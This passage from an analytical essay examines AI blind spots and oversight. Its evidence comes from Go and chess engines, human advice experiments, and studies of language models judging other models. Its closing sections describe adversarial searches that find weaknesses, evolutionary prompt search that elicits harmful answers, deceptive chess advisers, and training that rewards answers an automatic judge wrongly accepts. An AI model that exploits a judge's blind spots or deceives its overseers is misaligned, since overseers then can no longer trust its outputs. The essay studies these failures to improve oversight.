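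They also calculate that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in familiar positions but only 3.8% on random boards, where GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens. They take this as a sign that reasoning mainly amplifies what the model has memorised. In centipawns, however, the reduction per 1,000 tokens was smallest in familiar positions, at about 12, compared with about 36 in nearby positions and 32 on random boards. There was far more loss to remove on the unfamiliar boards, so we can't tell from either calculation whether a token of reasoning is more useful when the position is familiar.

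GPT-5 used much more reasoning on random boards and still played far worse there. This fits prediction 5, but the random positions may have been harder. A better test would give the model familiar and unfamiliar positions that need equally long calculations, then increase its reasoning in steps, as the Go researchers did with search visits.

### Puzzles that expose an engine's search

Plaskett's puzzle is a composed chess problem with a deeply hidden checkmate. *Chess AI* (2021) used it to compare Stockfish, whose main strength is its search, with Leela Chess Zero, which relies more on its neural network. Stockfish did better, but the paper concludes that engines fell short of expert human performance on the puzzle, because solving it took more than a reasonable amount of computing. It also suggests that Leela would probably improve with more self-play.

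A selective search can fail on a puzzle like this if one necessary move looks so bad that the policy head gives it almost no probability. A search that relies less on learned move probabilities should miss such moves less often, which would explain Stockfish's advantage. The paper speculates that the former world champion Mikhail Tal may have pictured the final checkmate first and then worked out how to reach it. A chess player who recognises a possible final position can search with a goal in mind, whereas these engines only work forwards from the current board. This appealing explanation rests on one puzzle and a guess about one exceptional player.

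Penrose positions, named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, are hard for engines mainly because engines misevaluate them. In the best-known one, Black has far more pieces, but a wall of blocked pawns traps the strongest of them, and White can draw by moving the king back and forth on squares that Black's bishops can't attack. A person who sees this doesn't need to calculate dozens of moves. An engine that gives too much weight to Black's extra pieces can search for a long time without reaching a position that corrects its estimate, because little changes from move to move.

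Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tried to reduce such failures by replacing a single AlphaZero player with a team of different ones. One network represents all of them, and an extra input selects which one it plays as. The players developed different styles and specialised in different openings. Together they solved more puzzles than ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions, and gained about 50 Elo points over it. By the Elo formula, that corresponds to scoring about 57% against an opponent that was previously equal in strength.

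A team can help with a neglected move because only one of its players has to give that move a reasonable probability. But the team still has to choose among its players' suggestions, and if it relies on value estimates, a confident but wrong evaluation can outweigh a correct one. In Go, a team would have a better chance against ring attacks if some of its players evaluated rings correctly. If they all learned from games in which large rings almost never appear, they might all make the same mistake.

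## What this means for human and machine oversight

A team of AlphaZero players is little help when all its members make the same mistake, and a person or second model checking a system's work is also little help if they share the system's mistake. A checker that is much weaker than the system overall can still catch an error caused by a blind spot, as long as it judges that kind of position well. Pelrine, for example, thought a near-beginner might have saved KataGo's ring of stones, though he himself knew where to look.

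The opposite risk is that an AI's suggestion could narrow a person's search. Someone who receives a plausible answer may test it carefully and never consider what it leaves out. In the Einstellung experiments, expert chess players who had a good first idea kept looking at the squares relevant to it, even while they said they were searching for something better. Applying this result to AI suggestions is an inference, because the familiar idea in those experiments came from the players' own memory. A direct test would show Go players complete and broken rings, give half of them KataGo's estimate of who is winning, and compare how many in each group notice the danger.

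### People who receive a wrong suggestion

Wrong AI suggestions mislead people in other fields too, and experience gives only some protection. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer made more errors than people who saw no suggestion. When shown only the AI's answer, tutors got 66% of these questions wrong and the online participants got 75.5% wrong. They would have got some of these questions wrong without the AI too, so the percentages overstate its influence.

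Experience can also lead people to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Those who ignored it were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. Novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. But in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), beginners at the negotiation game Diplomacy did not follow an AI adviser blindly.

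### Chess players and their advisers

Chess players can also be stubborn about advice. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked 102 tournament players in Lebanon to judge whether White or Black had a slight or large advantage in each of 20 positions. The players had eight minutes for each set of ten, then saw another person's answers and had four minutes to revise their own.

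One adviser had a rating of 2335 and was right on 75% of the positions. The other was a casual player who was right on 15%, which is worse than guessing. Roughly half of the players knew which adviser they had. The rest knew only that the two were equally likely. The table covers the cases where a player's first answer differed from the adviser's.

| Players | Adviser | Kept their own answer | Switched to the adviser's |
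|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-rated or unrated half | Known to be strong | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Lower-rated or unrated half | Known to be weak | 78.8% | 14.0% |
| Lower-rated or unrated half | Unknown | 64.3% | 27.3% |
| Higher-rated half | Known to be strong | 52.5% | 42.5% |
| Higher-rated half | Known to be weak | 83.9% | 9.5% |
| Higher-rated half | Unknown | 79.7% | 15.3% |

Good advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points in both groups, from 32.9% to 42.5% in the weaker half and from 41.2% to 50.8% in the stronger. If players had followed it whenever they could expect to benefit, the gains would have been 30 points for the weaker half and 22 for the stronger. When players didn't know who was advising them, Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. Copying the unknown adviser every time would have given them about 45% correct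 answers (the average of 75% for good advice and 15% for bad), well above the weaker half's own 31%.

Players kept at least 93% of their answers when the adviser agreed with them. This is sensible if the two judgements are independent. But if a person and an AI share a blind spot, their agreement removes the person's main reason to look again.

The advisers in this experiment were human and gave no reasons, so players might treat a chess engine differently. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment that compared AI warnings with AI move recommendations, with about 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. But the AI in that study was highly accurate, so the results can't show whether people would notice a bad recommendation.

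Even a correct recommendation can be hard to use, since an engine's best move may lead to a position that a weaker player can't handle. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found that when advice was rare, moves that accounted for the player's likely later mistakes worked better than the engine's best moves, especially for low- and mid-skilled players. The engine's moves became more competitive as advice became more frequent. The human study assumed that players followed every recommendation exactly, so it didn't test whether they would reject a bad one.

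The design of *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) could help answer that question. Its 68 non-expert players played nine short games a day for three days. They played the first three and last three games of each day without help. In the middle three, some groups received move suggestions, with or without reasons. If researchers planted a systematic error in the suggestions, the last three games would show whether players had picked it up.

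### Advisers who mislead on purpose

Bad advice from a system with a blind spot isn't meant to deceive, but it poses some of the same difficulties for the recipient as advice from a dishonest adviser. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed that people practise with chess programs that try to pass as benevolent advisers. A deceptive program's only goal might be, for example, to get a queen captured at some point in the game. The paper warns that AI developers who outsmart a chess adviser might wrongly conclude that they could safely handle a much more powerful system.

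Volunteers have since played a few informal games in which one honest and two dishonest human advisers helped a weaker player against a chess program. In one game, the advised player won, but afterwards gave a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. The group had also rejected a good pawn advance suggested by the honest adviser because it looked like a suspicious sacrifice. In another game, a near-beginner who was short of time made a capture that the honest adviser had called a blunder, and lost. Two games can't show how often deception works, but in both, people who couldn't follow the calculation had to judge advice by how plausible it looked. Advice from a confident program with a blind spot would easily look plausible to them.

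### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Overseers might do better if they first learned some of what the system knows. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with four top grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero in four steps:

1. They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These were likely to involve ideas that the program learned late in training.
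2. They compared the network's internal activity along AlphaZero's chosen line of play with its activity along worse lines from the same search. For each concept, they looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger in the chosen line (or weaker, if the plan was to avoid something) and involved as few parts of the network as possible.
3. They kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in such positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
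4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for those concepts too well.

The grandmasters solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
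|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up a queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

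The improvement is encouraging, but how much of it came from the concepts is uncertain. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each gain or loss was a whole number of puzzles, that breakdown implies a standard error of at least about 0.3, so the average is less precise than reported, though the improvement is probably still better than chance. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions. The lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They did run such a comparison with AI students, which learned more from the concept examples than from random positions.

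The main limitation for oversight is that the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who had learned a mistaken idea from the program would have scored just as well. Such lessons could help people avoid rejecting a good move because it looks odd, but they are unlikely to reveal a blind spot. The concepts come from AlphaZero's own play, and blind spots tend to involve positions that this play rarely reaches. The network's knowledge may also be harder to translate into human concepts in the deeper layers, where it matters most. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a strong chess network, but with only 50 to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers.

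Learning from a program may also make people less independent of it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence increased over the period, bringing professionals' play closer to that of Go engines. The increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. They also cite research linking AI exposure in board games to better moves but also to convergence on fewer patterns.

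None of this shows that professionals have begun to misjudge rings. But the study shows how easily a result can be checked with a system related to the one that produced it. It calculated its measure with KataGo and checked the result with Leela Zero, which has the same weakness. Rings are too rare to affect the study's averages much, but the same check would be worthless in a study of rings.

### Two checkers with one blind spot

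A second checker helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each checker misses 100 of them. If the checkers miss errors independently, about 1% (0.1 × 0.1), or 10 errors, will get past both, compared with 100 if they miss exactly the same ones.

Now suppose the checkers share a blind spot, so both miss the same 50 errors. Each still misses 100 errors in total, so it misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3%. If those misses are independent, both checkers miss about 950 × 0.053 × 0.053 = 2.6 of them. Together with the 50 in the blind spot, about 53 errors get through, more than five times as many as with independent checkers.

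| Number of checkers | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 50.0 |

Adding more checkers of the same kind can never bring the number of missed errors below 50. A worse checker with different weaknesses, such as an amateur who checks a Go program for rings of stones, would help much more. If the second checker misses 30% of ordinary errors but catches every error in the first one's blind spot, only 50 × 0.3 = 15 errors get past both.

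In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher Alex Moehring says he and his colleagues found that people tend not to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. He suggests training AI tools to focus on information the person isn't already using. That might make a tool less accurate on its own but more useful to the person working with it.

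### How similar language models' mistakes are

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade or supervise another, so it matters how often models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this similarity with a formula that allows for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

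In the simplest version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions, so high agreement between good models isn't suspicious in itself. The two checkers with a shared blind spot agree on about 90.5% of errors, which gives a similarity of (0.905 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.47. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every possible answer.

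They then had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because accurate models tend to resemble one another, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41%).

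Goel and colleagues compare AI judges' favouritism toward similar models to recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. Much of it may have a simpler cause, which is that a judge without an answer key will probably accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. If so, using a judge from another developer reduces the favouritism only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

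That difference may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The cause is unknown, but the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A different network design may not be enough to prevent it. Ring attacks raise a similar doubt, because they also worked on a Go program that used a transformer instead of convolution.

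Differences between models are also useful in training. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had been less similar (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy).

Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on questions with fixed answer options, although the judges graded free-text answers. The models are from 2024 or earlier. The results are also correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody yet has a good way to do that. The results still show that agreement between two language models is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their errors were independent.

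### Looking for blind spots in advance

People and other models will not reliably notice such errors during use, so it is better to find them beforehand. The table compares how well four methods might have found three of the failures from earlier sections. The entries are judgements made with hindsight, because nobody has run all four methods on the same systems.

| Method | KataGo's rings | Language models on random chess boards | Famous riddles with the trick removed |
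|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rare kinds of input | Only if testers think of rings | Yes | Probably not |
| Consistency checks | Only with the right comparison | Yes | Yes, with paired versions |
| Trained adversary | Yes | Probably, but simpler tests are enough | Probably |
| Watching for longer reasoning | No | Yes, for GPT-5 | Unknown |

Testing by rarity means estimating how common each kind of input was in training and testing the rare kinds most heavily. It would have quickly revealed the illegal moves on random chess boards and the chess network's weaker play in Chess960. But there are far too many rare Go positions to test, and hardly any random sample of them would contain a large ring with a small group inside. A tester must first think of rings as a category, as David Wu did before the attack. Rarity also doesn't distinguish the positions KataGo misjudges from those it handles well,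 since a broken ring is almost as rare as a complete one. The altered riddles would score as familiar on most measures because their wording is so close to a famous text.

Consistency checks work even when nobody knows the right answer, but they miss errors that a system makes consistently. KataGo could misjudge a ring and its mirror image in the same way and pass the test. Moving one stone to break the ring would expose the mistake, but a tester would have to know that the ring mattered. For the riddles, a tester could give a model the original and the altered version and require different answers. The passing trick would have been easier to catch, because a tester could compare the network's estimate after its last move with the score under the rules. But that test would need games that ended with hopeless stones still on the board, which ordinary opponents rarely produce.

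The great advantage of a trained adversary is that it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what matters. Trained adversaries found the passing trick, the ring attack and the later variants. But training one is expensive, and failure to find an attack is only weak evidence that none exists, since the original ring adversary seemed stuck for a long time before it learned to beat deep search. An adversary also tends to repeat whatever works, so it may find one weakness many times and miss the others.

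*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a search for varied weaknesses in an AI agent that plays a football video game. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas based on the ball's position. For each area, it kept the situation where the agent did worst compared with a reference player, altered it slightly, and kept the new version if the agent did even worse. This found a range of weaknesses, including mistakes with the offside rule. The search can miss mistakes that the reference player also makes, so in Go, Leela Zero would have been a poor reference for finding the weakness involving rings of stones.

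A system's behavior may also show that an input is unfamiliar. GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on random boards as on familiar ones, so reasoning length alone would have given an overseer good reason to check those answers. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6's answers on random boards often ran past the length limit. There was no such sign with KataGo, since its search had a fixed number of visits per move and its estimate stayed above 99%.

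Treating long reasoning as a warning sign would raise many false alarms, because ordinary difficulty also makes reasoning longer. A more serious problem is that a familiar but wrong answer may come quickly. The chess players who missed the three-move mate gave up about as quickly as others found it. Researchers could check for this in language models by comparing how long they reason about original and altered riddles. If the lengths are the same, reasoning time will not reveal this kind of mistake.

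### Whether results from games carry over

Board games differ from most uses of AI in ways that could make these failures a poor guide to other systems. Language models, for instance, learn from explanations as well as examples. Their training text includes the rule for capturing stones, and a user can repeat it in the prompt. KataGo can learn about rings only from positions or from changes to its code. This is a good reason to expect some failures to be easier to repair in language models.

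A model that has read a rule may still fail to apply it. The rules of chess are all over the internet, yet GPT-5 made illegal moves on most of the random boards when it reasoned very little. It made far fewer when it reasoned more, so the explanations in its training text were evidently useful but took time to apply. Models similarly failed on riddles whose tricks had been removed, though these required no knowledge the models lacked.

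A second objection is that games have exact rules for deciding who won. When KataGo loses, nobody can dispute the result, and an adversary can learn from millions of such results. Legal judgements, forecasts and research plans usually can't be scored so clearly, so testers in those fields would struggle to train an adversary, or even to agree that a given answer was a mistake.

Feedback that is vaguer than a game result makes blind spots harder to find but gives no reason to think they are less common. KataGo received a correct result for every game it played in training and still misjudged rings of stones, so vaguer feedback seems unlikely to leave fewer gaps. Testers can also find some errors without a referee, by checking whether a system's answers are consistent. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to predict sporting records for a series of years, and some forecasts got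 worse over time, which is impossible for a record. They also found that GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to recommend bail for a suspect after they added crimes to the suspect's history. These models are old, but the method doesn't depend on the model. Without a referee, though, it can't estimate how often a system is wrong.

The strongest objection is that some systems have no adversary looking for their blind spots. KataGo lost because an adversary steered it into positions that almost never arise otherwise. Patients aren't trying to defeat a system that reads X-rays, so a one-in-a-million weakness may hardly matter there.

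How much a blind spot matters depends on how often the system is used and how much harm each failure does. A system that answers 100 million questions a day would meet a one-in-a-million case about 100 times a day. Some systems also face opponents, such as spammers and people who try to get around a model's safeguards. Samvelyan used an evolutionary search to produce varied prompts that led language models to give harmful answers, and the method has helped to test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. This is good evidence that methods of searching for failures in game-playing systems can also work on language models, even if the two kinds of system fail in different ways.

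Training can also exploit blind spots as an opponent would, even when no one intends harm. If a developer trains a model to get good marks from an automatic judge, the training rewards any answer that the judge wrongly accepts. The model needs no prior information about the judge's blind spot, just as KataGo's adversary began with no knowledge of Go. Evidence from board games can't show how often this happens. Where it does, the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers will overstate its accuracy on the answers it receives after training.
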